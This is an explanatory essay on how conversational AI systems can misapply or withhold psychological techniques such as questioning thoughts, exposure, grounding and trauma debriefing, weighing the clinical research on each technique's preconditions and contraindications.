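# Checking therapeutic preconditions before an AI applies a psychological technique

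## What psychological techniques assume about the person

Psychological techniques are deliberate procedures for easing distress or changing behaviour, such as questioning a frightening thought or guiding someone through slow breathing. Unlike someone who is just listening, a helper using a technique is trying to bring about a particular change by a particular route. Most techniques come from psychotherapy, where a clinician gets to know the person before choosing one. Conversational AI systems now use them too, often with people no clinician has seen. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that one in ten uses chatbots for emotional support. Only about half of US adults use chatbots, so the share among users is nearer one in five.

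Psychological techniques work only under certain conditions, and a chatbot can miss them. Suppose a man has worried for a month that his company will cut his job. He types that human resources confirmed it this morning and that his last day is the 30th. The chatbot answers that this sounds like a painful thought, and asks what evidence he has against the idea that he will lose his job. He has none. The question only makes sense if the thought might be wrong, and he has just said that it is right. He now has to argue that he really is losing his job, or conclude that the chatbot did not take in what he wrote.

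The same question works well on a very similar fear that, unlike the man's, is a prediction rather than a fact. In *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025) give the example of a client who has made a mistake at work and expects to be fired when the boss finds out. Asked for evidence against this, the client says that the boss has praised their work and, three months ago, offered them a promotion, and that a colleague who owned up to a mistake kept the job. The client ends with a milder thought, that the boss might want the mistake corrected.

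Designers can build the mistake into a script. The chatbot in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026) asks ten set questions. The eighth asks whether the trigger "justifies the intensity of your thoughts and feelings", and the ninth asks how seeing the trigger as a challenge rather than a threat could alter the response. Someone who has lost a job can reasonably answer yes to the eighth, but the chatbot still asks the ninth. The prompt in *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026) is more careful, since it calls for a thought that respects the difficult parts of the situation. But it also sets the goal before the user has typed anything, by directing the model to help the user write "a more balanced thought".

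### What each technique does and needs

Questioning a thought is part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured therapy that works on the links between thoughts, behaviour and distress. The full procedure is called *cognitive restructuring*. Berwian and colleagues describe a sequence in which the therapist and client identify an automatic thought, work out how it is distorted, and challenge the distortion, after which the client defends the new interpretation against the old one. *Examining the evidence*, which means listing what supports the thought and what counts against it, is one way to challenge the distortion. *Reappraisal* is the broader term for changing how one interprets a situation in order to change how one feels about it, with or without such a list.

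Examining the evidence for a thought assumes that the thought may be wrong and that the person has not already weighed the evidence. People tend to forget the second precondition. Someone who has spent three weeks going over every email from the boss will not learn much from doing it again, and the exercise may just encourage *rumination*, which is thinking about a problem repeatedly without moving towards an answer or an action. It can also encourage *reassurance seeking*, in which a person repeatedly asks for confirmation that a fear is unfounded, and the relief soon fades.

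*Exposure* changes fear through experience instead of argument. The person makes planned, sustained contact with a feared memory, sensation or situation, often starting with a mild version and working up, and learns that it is bearable or that the feared outcome does not come. Berwian and colleagues describe the learning with a standard formula from research on conditioning. Let V be what a person expects from a situation, with harm as a negative number, and let R be what actually happens. The gap between them, R − V, is the surprise, and the person's expectation moves by some fraction α of it:

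V(new) = V(old) + α × (R − V(old))

For illustration, suppose someone dreads parties, with V at −0.8 and α at 0.3. He goes to one and nothing bad happens, so R is 0. The surprise is +0.8 and his expectation rises to −0.56, so he is a bit less afraid. If he had expected nothing bad, with V at 0, there would have been no surprise and he would have learned nothing. If the other guests had humiliated him, with R at −1, his expectation would have fallen to −0.86 and he would have learned to be more afraid. Exposure therefore requires that the person expects something bad and that the situation is in fact safe. Berwian and colleagues point out that a client may feel safe, and so expect nothing bad, merely because the exercise takes place in the therapist's office.

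*Grounding* has a smaller aim, which is to lower distress by directing attention to the present surroundings or the body. Steven Hayes, in *what to do when your world is falling apart*, has readers name five things they can see and three they can hear, and adds that grounding "does not make the storm disappear". It fits when the distress itself is the obstacle and the next few minutes are safe enough to spend noticing things, even if the person's life is otherwise unsafe. The World Health Organization's illustrated guide *Doing What Matters in Times of Stress* begins with grounding, and it lists displacement and family violence among the causes of stress. But a woman whose partner is trying to break down the door should be getting help, and listing the colours in the room would delay that.

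In problem solving, the person names a practical difficulty, lists options, picks one and tries it. The person must be able to change some part of the difficulty and must want to start on it. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), which presents a manual for sorting what therapists do into ten kinds of "move", warns against "premature problem-solving before enough understanding or buy-in is present".

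Acceptance is close to the reverse. The person lets a painful feeling be there without fighting it and gets on with what matters to them. The World Health Organization guide calls this making room. It suits pain that nobody can remove, at least for now, and it depends on the person seeing that they are accepting a feeling and not a situation. A tenant whose landlord is unlawfully keeping the deposit may have to live with being angry for a while, but can still try to get the deposit back.

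Validation has conditions too, even though it looks like the safe choice when nothing else fits. The helper conveys that an emotion makes sense given what the person is going through. To do this, the helper must have understood the emotion correctly and be able to separate it from whatever the person believes. Baldo and colleagues state the rule as "validate emotion in context, not belief accuracy". If a man is convinced that his neighbours are poisoning him, a chatbot can acknowledge how frightening it is to feel unsafe at home without agreeing that he is being poisoned.

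### Preconditions, contraindications, timing and skill

A *precondition* is something that must be true of the person or situation for a technique to work as intended. A *contraindication* is something about them that makes the technique likely to harm. The word comes from medicine, and the National Cancer Institute's *contraindication* entry gives the example of aspirin, which a person with a bleeding disorder should avoid because it may cause excess bleeding. Having pain is a precondition for taking aspirin as a painkiller, and someone without pain who takes it mostly wastes a tablet. A failed precondition can also be a contraindication, as when the feared party really is hostile, but many failed preconditions only waste time and lose some of the person's trust.

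A technique can also be right for the person but come too early. The man who lost his job may have no use for help with his finances an hour after the meeting, but badly want it on Thursday. Psychotherapy researchers call getting this right "appropriate responsiveness", which *Exploring therapeutic responsiveness* explains as striving to do the right thing at the right time.

A helper can also choose the right technique but apply it badly, for instance by firing off four challenges in a row. *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* distinguishes adherence, which is whether the therapist used the right procedures, from competence, which is how well the therapist carried them out. According to the paper, this distinction matters little in everyday practice, where the overall standard of treatment is more important. It is still useful to people building a chatbot, because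 the two problems need different fixes. Warmer wording would have improved a clumsy question to the client who feared the boss, but it would not have helped the man with a leaving date.

Published guidance tends to mix failed preconditions with problems of timing and skill. Baldo and colleagues' card for "challenge", the move that includes examining the evidence, lists as contraindications too little trust, an immediate need for safety or emotional support, and a delivery that would come across as shaming or arguing. Too little trust is a failed precondition, a weakness in the *working alliance*, which is the trust and agreement on goals and tasks between a person and whoever is helping them. The need for support first is usually a matter of timing, and shaming is a failure of skill. A model that treats the card as one list learns to hold back in all three situations, although the last only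 requires kinder wording.

It can also be hard to know that a technique is in use at all. Baldo and colleagues code a therapist's turn by its function, so a question that tests a belief counts as a challenge even if it looks like plain curiosity. When five licensed psychologists applied the coding manual, their agreement was only 0.34 on challenges, compared with 0.71 on simple inquiry, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A chatbot may well be challenging someone when its designers believe it is just asking a question.

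### A hard case

Late at night, a woman tells a chatbot that her biopsy result came back that afternoon showing cancer, and that her children will grow up without her. She cannot stop shaking. Should the chatbot help her examine the evidence for these thoughts?

Her message contains two thoughts. One is the diagnosis, which is settled, and questioning it would repeat the mistake made with the man who lost his job. The other is her prediction about her children, which is still open because it depends on the type and stage of the cancer and on treatment, and she may know very little about these yet. The precondition may therefore well hold for the prediction, even though she has just had her worst fear confirmed.

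Her distress is harder to classify, and clinicians disagree about cases like it. *Who blends in and why (not)?* reports interviews with 14 psychotherapists about which patients should get blended care, which combines online exercises with ordinary sessions. Eight saw high distress as a reason not to offer it, because starting early might overwhelm the patient, and they preferred to introduce it later. Three wondered whether highly distressed patients might be especially suitable.

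It helps to ask what would have to change before the technique could work. This woman probably needs some sleep and a conversation with her oncologist first, so the problem is timing. The technique would be contraindicated if, for example, she had a history of looking up survival odds for hours and getting more frightened each time, which a chatbot couldn't tell from her message. Skill also matters, because even next week it would be cruel to ask for her evidence that she will die, when asking what the doctors have said about treatment would bring out the same facts.

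Timing overlaps with preconditions, because whether someone is calm enough to think is also a fact about them, and one could call it a precondition that they don't meet tonight. Timing still deserves its own name because when only the timing is wrong, the chatbot should wait and come back to the thought rather than drop it.

### Misapplied and withheld techniques

A *misapplied technique* is one used when its preconditions do not hold, and a *withheld technique* is one avoided or interrupted when they do. If the client who feared the boss had received only sympathy, they would have been just as frightened that night and would not have examined the promotion offer.

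Clinical researchers already record when therapists omit a skill. *Cognitive behavioural therapy versus supportive therapy for persistent positive symptoms*, the plan for a trial with psychotic patients, uses a scale on which raters mark a therapist's skills as appropriately included, inappropriately omitted or appropriately omitted. None of these codes covers a skill that the therapist used but should have left out.

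A chatbot can make both errors in one reply. Suppose someone with panic attacks is riding a bus as a planned exposure and writes that their heart is racing. The racing heart is part of the exercise. If the chatbot starts a grounding routine to slow it, it misapplies grounding and cuts the exposure short.

More often, reducing one error increases the other. In a hypothetical group of 100 users who each voice a fear, 70 of the fears are open to question and 30 are settled facts. A chatbot that always examines the evidence misapplies the technique 30 times, while one that never does so withholds it 70 times when it was needed. A third chatbot holds back whenever the user writes something like "I found out". Suppose that phrase turns up in 24 of the settled cases but also in 14 of the open ones, from people who found out that a colleague was fired and fear they are next. This chatbot misapplies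 the technique 6 times and withholds it 14 times from people who needed it. Widening the list of warning phrases would probably catch some of the remaining 6, but more people who needed the technique would not get it. Reducing both errors together requires better information about the user.

For the same reason, a test that counts only misapplied techniques gives the highest score to a chatbot that never uses one. A *paired case* guards against this with two test conversations that are identical except that a precondition holds in one and fails in the other, so a chatbot that always does the same thing cannot pass both. The scorer is often a *model judge*, a language model that rates another model's replies against a rubric.

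### What a therapist knows and a chatbot does not

Therapists seldom have to judge any of this from one message. As Berwian and colleagues note, exposure and cognitive restructuring are usually part of a course of therapy that includes a diagnostic assessment, time to build an alliance, and 5 to 20 sessions of the main treatment. By the time a therapist asks for evidence against a thought, they normally have an intake assessment, a diagnosis, and some memory of how the client responded to the last such question. They can also see the client's face and hear their voice go flat.

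A general chatbot usually has little besides the text of the conversation. Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, but the chatbot often starts with no information about the person. Research simulations can provide more. Baldo and colleagues gave their AI clinician an intake record with the person's age, main difficulty, physical conditions and sleep troubles, along with a history of topics from earlier sessions. Someone who opens a general chatbot provides none of this unless they think to type it.

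People who use AI for mental health support are not a low-risk group either. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* cautions that estimates of their number vary widely with the sample and with what counts as support. But Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a study in which almost half of the generative AI users in severe psychological distress turned to it for help.

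Each kind of missing information makes a different condition hard to check. A chatbot that can't see a person's face or hear their voice can easily mistake shock for calm. Without a diagnosis, it may not recognise that a question about germs comes from obsessive-compulsive disorder. A chatbot with no memory of earlier conversations will treat the fortieth request for reassurance about the same mole as the first and offer to go through the evidence, as would be sensible for a first request.

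## When questioning a thought helps and when it does not

Cognitive restructuring has several steps, and each can fail for its own reason. For example, a doctoral student whose supervisor has not answered an email for six days might tell a chatbot that everything is falling apart.

### What each step needs

The first step is to find a specific thought. "Everything is falling apart" is too vague to check. If a student says this after her supervisor stops replying, the chatbot can ask what she is afraid the silence means. She may answer that her supervisor has read her draft chapter and is going to drop her, and evidence can count for or against that prediction. Some distress contains no such thought. A widower who misses his wife at breakfast isn't predicting or concluding anything, so a chatbot that looks for a thought to question will probably have to invent one.

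Questioning a thought also requires room for doubt about whether the thought is true or whether dwelling on it helps. The student doesn't have to feel this doubt herself. She may be certain that her supervisor will drop her and still be wrong, and the technique is largely meant for people in that position.

The user must also be able to weigh evidence at that moment. Kobylińska and Kusev (2019), in *Flexible Emotion Regulation*, review experiments in which people could either reappraise something upsetting or distract themselves from it. They preferred reappraisal when the material was mild and distraction when it was intense. In the diary study *Too Little, Too Much*, people reappraised most on days when their emotions were of average strength, and less when the emotions were very weak or very strong. Both findings are about what people choose on their own, so a very upset person might still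 manage to reappraise with help. But they give a chatbot some reason to start with something easier when a user can barely type.

Questioning a thought also depends on trust. When the chatbot asks the student about evidence, she has to consider that she may be wrong. If she thinks the chatbot is taking her supervisor's side, she will defend the thought instead of examining it.

Finally, she needs an alternative thought that fits the facts and that she can believe. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, graded such thoughts from 0 to 3. "Maybe it is not that bad" scored 1 because it is vague reassurance. "My friend may just be busy" scored 2 because it offers another explanation but little evidence. To score 3, the writer had to separate facts from inferences, give another explanation and reach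 a balanced conclusion. The student might write, "All I know is that he hasn't replied. In March he took two weeks to answer and then praised my work. I will ask him on Monday." If he had already dropped her, she could not honestly write such a thought, and she would need a different sort of help.

### When the thought is true

CBT has ways to help people whose worst thoughts are accurate. Judith Beck, who heads the Beck Institute, a CBT training centre, describes two in *How CBT Therapists Help Clients with Real Life Problems* (2025). She calls it a myth that CBT attributes all distress to distorted thinking.

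Ashley lost her house in a hurricane that also destroyed most of her community. "We've lost everything," she said, and asked what she could do. In Beck's view she didn't need psychotherapy. A volunteer at the shelter helped her sort through her options, which were to stay with friends whose homes were intact, move in with an aunt two states away, or find money for a motel. She decided to call the aunt. She was still upset but felt more in control.

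Mark's house burned down, along with every other house in his neighbourhood. He too said "We've lost everything", but he added that he was failing his family and that they would not survive the disaster. He had become depressed and could not make decisions. The two began with the same true sentence. Only what followed showed that they needed different help, so a chatbot that reacts to the first sentence alone would treat them alike.

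Beck lists eight questions a therapist might ask someone like Mark, and only one is about evidence that the thought is true. Two are about the best outcome he can reasonably expect and the most realistic one. Two are about usefulness, including "If true, is it helpful?" Another two are about how he can cope now that the worst has happened and what he can constructively do. The last is about what he would tell his best friend in the same situation. If a man's house has burned down, a helper could ask him every question except the one about evidence without implying doubt that it happened.

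The questions improved Mark's view of himself, but he kept predicting disaster even after he saw that this was harming him. Beck asked what he gained from it. Mark said that worrying let him plan ahead and that he couldn't stop. These are both beliefs about worry, which can be questioned even when the loss can't. When they examined the first belief, Mark saw that his worrying had produced no plans. To test the second, Beck had him worry hard for a couple of minutes, then spend about five minutes bringing his attention back to his breathing whenever it wandered. Mark felt calmer and agreed to practise daily with a recording.

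Beck describes three ways to respond to a true thought, and the man from the previous section, whose job ends on the 30th, could use all of them. He can work on the problem by checking his severance terms and applying for other jobs. If he has gone from "I lost my job" to "nobody will hire me at 54", he can examine that conclusion, because it does not follow from the fact. He can also work towards accepting what he can't change, such as no longer seeing his colleagues every day, and Beck would have him turn his attention to what he can still control. Where to start depends on what he can still change and whether he has concluded more than the facts support.

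Mark's case is weak evidence because he is one client, his own therapist describes his recovery, and nobody can know how he would have done without the questions. The case is more useful as a record of what a leading CBT teacher tells therapists to do. By that standard, a chatbot that asks a newly homeless man for evidence against his loss is doing CBT badly.

### Discrimination and abuse

Beck names no one responsible for the hurricane or the fire in her examples. When another person is causing the harm, questioning the victim's thoughts can add to it. For example, an engineer's firm has three times promoted a less experienced man over her, and her manager has remarked that clients prefer dealing with men. She tells a chatbot that the firm will never promote her. If the chatbot asks for other explanations, she has to argue her manager's case. If this happens often, she may learn to distrust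 an accurate reading of her situation, while the firm continues to treat her the same way.

The objection applies to a premise of the method, not just to clumsy wording. Berwian and colleagues describe the cognitive part of CBT as holding that "external events do not cause us to feel and do things", but that our interpretations of those events do. To someone suffering discrimination, that can sound as if the problem is how she looks at it.

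Defenders of CBT can reply that a competent therapist also tests what a thought means to the person and whether it is useful. The engineer may well be right about her firm. But if she has also concluded that she must be a mediocre engineer, that does not follow from what the firm did, and she can question it without weakening her complaint. Questioning it may even make it easier for her to file one. Some evidence also suggests that changing one's thinking can help people in poor circumstances. Brockman, Ciarrochi and colleagues (2023) compared people by how well their lives met their needs for connection, competence and autonomy. Reappraisal was much more strongly associated with better mood among people whose needs were less well met than among those whose needs were better met. But this is a correlation with mood, and someone can feel better in a situation she ought to leave.

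The weakest part of the reply is about usefulness. Suppose a woman's husband has threatened to kill her if she leaves, and she thinks about it all day. Asking her whether it helps to keep thinking about this treats her vigilance as a bad habit, when it may be keeping her alive. A helper should treat that thought as information about danger and talk with her about safety. She may also believe that she provokes him, and the helper can question that thought. So the reply works only if the helper can tell the two thoughts apart and doesn't question the accurate one. It also applies only to competent CBT, which excludes a chatbot whose whole method is to ask a stock question about evidence.

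### When the person could change the situation

Even in less dangerous situations, someone who feels better about a problem may do less to solve it. Suppose a student has until Friday to appeal an unfair mark and is angry enough to fill in the form. If a chatbot helps her see the mark as a small setback, she may miss the deadline. Psychologists have proposed that reappraisal might do harm in some situations because unpleasant emotions push people to act and reappraisal weakens that push. Feeling better does not have this drawback when nobody can change the situation.

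The more general idea is *strategy-situation fit*, or how well a way of coping suits the situation. Troy, Willroth and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological Resilience*, trace this idea to decades of research on coping, according to which no strategy is good or bad in itself. If this idea is right, a chatbot should check whether someone can control a problem before helping them see it differently.

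Troy, Shallcross and Mauss tested the idea in 2013 with 170 people who had recently been through a stressful event. They measured each person's skill at reappraisal, how controllable the stress was and how depressed the person felt. Kobylińska and Kusev report that people who were better at reappraisal were less depressed if their stress was uncontrollable but more depressed if it was controllable. The study did not assign participants to either kind of stress.

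Being good at reappraisal is different from using it, so Haines, Gleeson and colleagues (2016), in *The Wisdom to Know the Difference*, followed people through their daily lives. For a week, an app prompted 74 adults aged 18 to 32 about ten times a day. Each time they rated from 0 to 100 how far they had changed their way of thinking about things and how much they had been in control of what had happened. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation for each person:

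reappraisal now = usual reappraisal + b × (control now − usual control)

The full version also accounts for the passage of time and for reappraisal at the previous prompt. A negative b means the person reappraises more when they have less control, which is a good fit on this theory. A positive b means the opposite.

For the average person, b was almost exactly zero. It was higher among people with more depression, anxiety, stress or neuroticism, as the theory predicts. It was also higher among people with more social anxiety or lower self-esteem, but those two results could be due to chance. How much people reappraised overall was unrelated to their well-being. The differences in b were small. When someone's sense of control rose by about 22 points, a typical change, people with fairly high depression scores reappraised about 1 point more on the 100-point scale, and people with fairly low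 scores reappraised about 1.3 points less.

*Preregistered Direct Replication and Extension of "The Wisdom to Know the Difference"* (Willroth, Young and colleagues, 2025) repeated the 2013 study with nearly four times as many people, 285 US adults, following a plan registered in advance. It found no evidence for strategy-situation fit, even after allowing for likely confounders. Troy and Mauss, who ran the 2013 study, co-authored the replication, so the failure is hard to blame on hostile researchers.

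In *Coping Flexibility* (Leslie-Miller, Joormann and Quinn, 2024), 75 students described the most stressful event of their day every evening for a week. They rated how stressful and controllable it was, and reported how they had coped and how depressed they felt. This produced 409 usable diaries. The researchers grouped positive reframing, acceptance, humour, religion and emotional support together as emotion-focused coping, and compared each student's days with that student's own average.

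On unusually stressful days when students had little control, those who used more of this coping felt less depressed. The coefficient was −0.25 when control was one standard deviation below the student's average and −0.40 when it was two below. The opposite pattern, when control was high, was much weaker. There was no reliable link at one standard deviation above average (0.06), and more coping went with more depressed mood only at two above (0.21). Control ratings averaged 2.5 out of 5, so two standard deviations above average is about 4.5, near the top of the scale, and few days can have been like that. On days of ordinary stress, the researchers found no link at any level of control. They also expected practical, problem-focused coping to help more when students had control, but found no reliable evidence that it did.

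When Leslie-Miller and colleagues analyzed each strategy separately, only positive reframing and acceptance showed the pattern. The pattern also appeared in the next day's mood, after adjusting for the current day's. That makes it somewhat more plausible that coping affects mood, but the analyses were exploratory, and the study was small and not preregistered.

None of this research can show that reappraising a solvable problem makes anyone worse off. Depressed people may use reappraisal more often or misjudge how much control they have, and a third factor, such as a run of bad luck, could affect both coping and mood. Haines and colleagues note that people with lower well-being may try harder to manage all their emotions when they have more control. The proposed mechanism is even further from being tested, because the researchers didn't check whether people who felt better went on to do less.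 To test it, they would have to randomly assign some people with a solvable problem to reappraise it, then count how many in each group acted. The participants also reappraised without prompting from a therapist or chatbot.

A designer should not forbid questioning a thought just because the user could change the situation. Since the replication failed, such a rule would withhold a useful technique from many people on very weak evidence. It is still sensible to ask the student whether there is a deadline, because she could lose the chance to appeal if she missed it. She can reconsider how she sees the mark after she submits the form.

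### Trust, and how to ask

The case for trust as a precondition rests partly on a small study of what therapists do when trust breaks down. In *Predicting the Effect of Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, Castonguay, Goldfried and colleagues (1996) studied 30 depressed clients in cognitive therapy, some of whom also took medication. Clients improved more when the working alliance was stronger, and less when therapists concentrated more on how distorted thoughts were causing clients' symptoms, a technique specific to cognitive therapy.

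Castonguay and colleagues looked more closely at the therapy to find out why. Some therapists had responded to strains in the alliance by pressing the cognitive rationale harder. If a client doubted that his thoughts were the problem, the therapist would explain again why they were. The researchers concluded that this seemed to worsen the strain and hinder the client's improvement.

The finding is tentative because it comes from 30 clients with no random assignment. The therapists may have pressed harder because their clients weren't getting better, which would produce the same correlation. The researchers based their explanation about strained alliances on case descriptions they made after seeing the correlation, and they did not test it separately. They still acted on it. In *Integrative Cognitive Therapy for Depression*, Castonguay, Schut and colleagues (2004) added procedures for repairing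 the alliance to the standard treatment and ran a preliminary study of the combination.

Later evidence about the alliance in general is less encouraging. *The Temporal Associations of Therapeutic Alliance and Manual Adherence* covers 98 depressed adults who were offered 22 weeks of CBT in a trial. Clients' ratings of the relationship did not predict how much they improved afterwards, and neither did therapists' ratings of how closely they had followed the manual. Clients who had already improved more rated the therapy as more helpful at the end, so good ratings may partly be a result of getting better. But clients rated the relationship only twice, in weeks 5 and 22, and ratings that far apart are unlikely to show the effect of a therapist handling one objection badly.

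The part of the 1996 study that is useful for a chatbot is narrow and easy to follow. If the doctoral student replies that the chatbot doesn't understand and is defending her supervisor, it should find out what it got wrong rather than ask for the evidence again in different words. If the lead turns out to be false, the conversation will be only one message longer.

Liu and colleagues ran a randomized experiment on a separate question, whether warmth makes a challenge easier to take. They asked 389 adults, most of them students, to imagine themselves in one of four everyday situations: a presentation fails, a friend doesn't answer a message, a teacher asks for heavy revisions, or they stumble over their words in public. Each situation came with a negative thought, such as that the friend may not care. Participants rated how far they would believe the thought and how bad they would feel, read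 one short text, and rated both again. The researchers had edited the texts from drafts by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model, and finalized the wording beforehand.

The texts came in four styles: neutral remarks about stress, empathy with no challenge, questions about the evidence, and empathy followed by questions about the evidence. Ratings in the table run from 1 to 7, except in the last column, which uses the 0 to 3 grades for alternative thoughts described earlier.

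| Text | Fall in belief | Fall in negative feeling | Felt preachy or pressuring | Quality of new thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.29 | 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.40 |
| Empathy | 0.58 | 0.74 | 2.67 | 1.80 |
| Evidence questions | 0.77 | 0.51 | 3.41 | 2.02 |
| Empathy, then evidence questions | 1.00 | 0.83 | 2.84 | 2.34 |

Evidence questions alone weakened the thought more than empathy did, but they brought less relief and readers found them the most preachy. Putting empathy before the questions removed most of the preachiness and produced the largest fall in belief. The combined text did not reliably reduce negative feeling more than empathy alone. The experiment didn't test questions followed by empathy, so it can't show that the order matters, although it plausibly does. Belief also fell by 0.58 after a text that didn't challenge the thought. People may find a bleak thought less convincing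 once they feel calmer, even if they have learned nothing new about it.

The experiment used imagined setbacks and single texts, with no follow-up, so its results are weak evidence about a frightened person in a long conversation. More basically, it is limited as evidence about preconditions because all four thoughts were doubtful inferences, like the one about the friend, and a fall in belief counted as success. If one of the stories had been about a man who had just lost his job, a text that made him doubt he had lost it would have scored well.

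## Which warnings about other techniques have evidence behind them

Therapists learn warnings about many other techniques, such as not to walk someone through a fresh trauma and to be careful with breathing exercises for people who panic. Some of these warnings come from randomized trials and others from a handful of case reports, and at least one that therapists followed for years turned out to be wrong. If a chatbot's designers collected dozens of warnings from textbooks and had the model hold back whenever one applied, any mistaken warning would make it withhold something useful.

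### What would count as evidence

To show that a technique harms people with some feature, researchers have to compare people with that feature who get the technique with similar people who don't. Suppose 30 of every 100 severely depressed people get worse during relaxation training, compared with 10 of every 100 others. That looks like a reason to keep severely depressed people away from relaxation. But the harm to them is

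harm = share who get worse with the technique − share who get worse without it

If 30 of every 100 severely depressed people get worse with the training and 30 of every 100 get worse without it, the training adds no harm. To show that depression makes the training risky, researchers must also find that the training adds less harm among people who aren't depressed. That takes a much larger study, and few exist.

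A warning has *trial evidence* when researchers randomly assigned the technique and people with the feature the warning is about did worse with it. It has *indirect evidence* when the support comes from correlations, case reports or trials of a related question. It is *clinical custom* when therapists teach it but hardly anyone has tested it. Custom can still be right when the reason for it is obvious without a trial. For example, a person in physical danger should get to safety before doing a breathing exercise.

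The best-known attempt to sort harmful treatments by evidence is psychologist Scott Lilienfeld's *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm* (2007), which lists 12 treatments. To be listed, a treatment had to have caused lasting harm to clients or others, and independent teams had to have found the same harm. Lilienfeld counted slowed recovery as harm. He classed ten treatments as "probably" harmful to some people, based on randomized trials or on rare, serious events that repeatedly followed the treatment, and two as "possibly" harmful, based on weaker evidence.

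Most of the list has little to do with preconditions. One entry is a therapy in which adults wrap children in blankets and squeeze them to re-enact birth, which is dangerous for any child and has suffocated several. But two entries are ordinary techniques that might be risky for particular people, namely grief counselling for people whose grief is normal and relaxation for people prone to panic.

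The entry on grief relied on a meta-analysis of 23 randomized trials, which found a small average benefit but estimated that 38% of clients would have done better without counselling. Among people grieving normally, nearly half reportedly got worse, compared with 17% of those whose grief was long-lasting or followed a sudden death.

The evidence for that warning has since weakened. In *Potentially harmful therapies* (2021), Williams, Botanov and colleagues re-examined the research behind the list. They extracted more than 560 statistical results from over 70 studies, according to the University of Kansas' *Study weighs evidence of psychological treatments deemed 'harmful'* (2021). They found that grief counselling was unlikely to cause harm and might have some benefit. They had too little data to judge boot camps for badly behaved teenagers. They affirmed likely harm only for debriefing after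 trauma and for "Scared Straight" programmes, which take young offenders into prisons to frighten them.

The re-examination is also limited because, as the researchers explain in Scientific American's *Some Psychological Interventions Are More Harmful Than Helpful*, studies reported fewer than 20% of the statistics in enough detail to check. Still, a designer who worked from the 2007 list might have a chatbot steer a man away from talking about his mother, who died at 91 after a long illness. On present evidence, talking about her would be harmless and might help him.

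### Debriefing after trauma

Psychological debriefing is a session held soon after a frightening event, usually within days. The helper asks the person to recount what happened, what they thought and what they felt, then explains that such reactions are normal and talks about what comes next. The aim is to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which the event keeps returning in memories or nightmares and the person avoids reminders of it. A chatbot does something similar if a user says she was in a car crash last night and it asks her to go through the crash moment by moment.

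*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 15 trials of single debriefing sessions held within a month of a trauma. Debriefing did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress. In one trial, the odds of having PTSD a year later were 2.51 times as high among people who had been debriefed (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 5.09). At that ratio, if 10 of every 100 people would have had PTSD without debriefing, about 22 would have it with debriefing. Most of the trials were of poor quality, but the reviewers concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop.

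In the longest follow-up, *Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims*, Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs (2000) randomly assigned 106 patients in an Oxford hospital to a one-hour debriefing or no debriefing, mostly within a day or two of the accident. Three years later, they assessed 61 of these patients and grouped them by how strongly they had first reported intrusive memories and avoidance. Debriefing made no difference for patients with mild early symptoms. Patients with strong early symptoms recovered without debriefing but still had symptoms if they had been debriefed.

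A contraindication needs this sort of comparison, and the result is alarming because these are the people a helper would most want to help. But the study's percentages imply that only about 17 of the 61 had strong early symptoms. Among them, the debriefed patients also had worse injuries, scoring 2.0 on a severity scale against 1.2 for the others. When the researchers adjusted for injuries, the effect of debriefing became borderline. Debriefed patients also reported more pain three years later, even after adjustment. An hour's conversation seems unlikely to have caused that, so the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

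Defenders of debriefing add that it was designed for teams such as fire crews, in longer sessions with trained leaders, and not for injured people alone in hospital. Stileman and Jones (2023), in *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, therefore reviewed 21 studies of debriefing after trauma at work. In studies that only compared people before and after debriefing, PTSD symptoms changed by −1.78 standard deviations, a very large improvement. In randomized trials the effect was −0.05, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.10. Most of the apparent improvement probably came from people recovering on their own.

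Stileman and Jones found a small benefit (−0.19) when they kept only controlled studies of single sessions, but many of those studies were not randomized. For working teams, then, there is no good evidence of either benefit or harm. A chatbot user is more like the Oxford patients, since she is alone and nobody trained is leading the session. Current guidance still advises against debriefing. Bandelow (2026), in *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, strongly recommends against it and warns that it may worsen symptoms.

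Mayou and colleagues still recommend immediate support and practical help, with a later check for people whose symptoms persist. If the woman wants to talk about the crash, the chatbot can listen rather than change the subject, but it shouldn't press her for details or tell her that she needs to get it all out. It can also ask whether she has someone with her and how she is getting home from hospital.

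User ratings are unlikely to reveal that using debriefing was a mistake. Lilienfeld notes that most people who are debriefed call it helpful, even when measurements of their symptoms show that it wasn't. They get better over the following weeks, as most people do after a trauma, and attribute the improvement to the session.

### Positive self-statements

Some people try to feel better by repeating sentences such as "I am strong". The warning is that this backfires for people with low self-esteem, who don't believe the sentence. *Positive self-statements* (Wood, Perunovic and Lee, 2009) reports two experiments that tested this idea. National Geographic's *The peril of positive thinking* describes them in detail.

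In the first experiment, 68 students, half with low self-esteem and half with high, spent four minutes writing down whatever they thought or felt. Half of each group also told themselves "I am a lovable person" every 15 seconds. Among students with low self-esteem, those who repeated the sentence felt worse afterward than those who didn't, and their notes mentioned being unlovable as often as being lovable. In the second experiment, 116 students thought about the same sentence. Students with low self-esteem felt worse if they considered only how it was true than if they also considered how it was not.

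Wood's explanation is that people reject a message too far from what they already believe, and may hold the old belief more firmly afterwards. A person who tries to think only good thoughts and fails may also take the failure as further proof that something is wrong with them.

This famous finding has not held up well. Flynn and Bordieri (2020), in *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, repeated the comparison with about 225 people, roughly three times as many as in the doorbell experiment. Repeating a positive statement made no difference to mood or self-esteem, regardless of people's initial self-esteem. A second study of 237 people found no difference between positive statements and writing about personal values, though it had no group that did neither. The original effect came from groups of about 17 students, so chance is a reasonable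 explanation for it.

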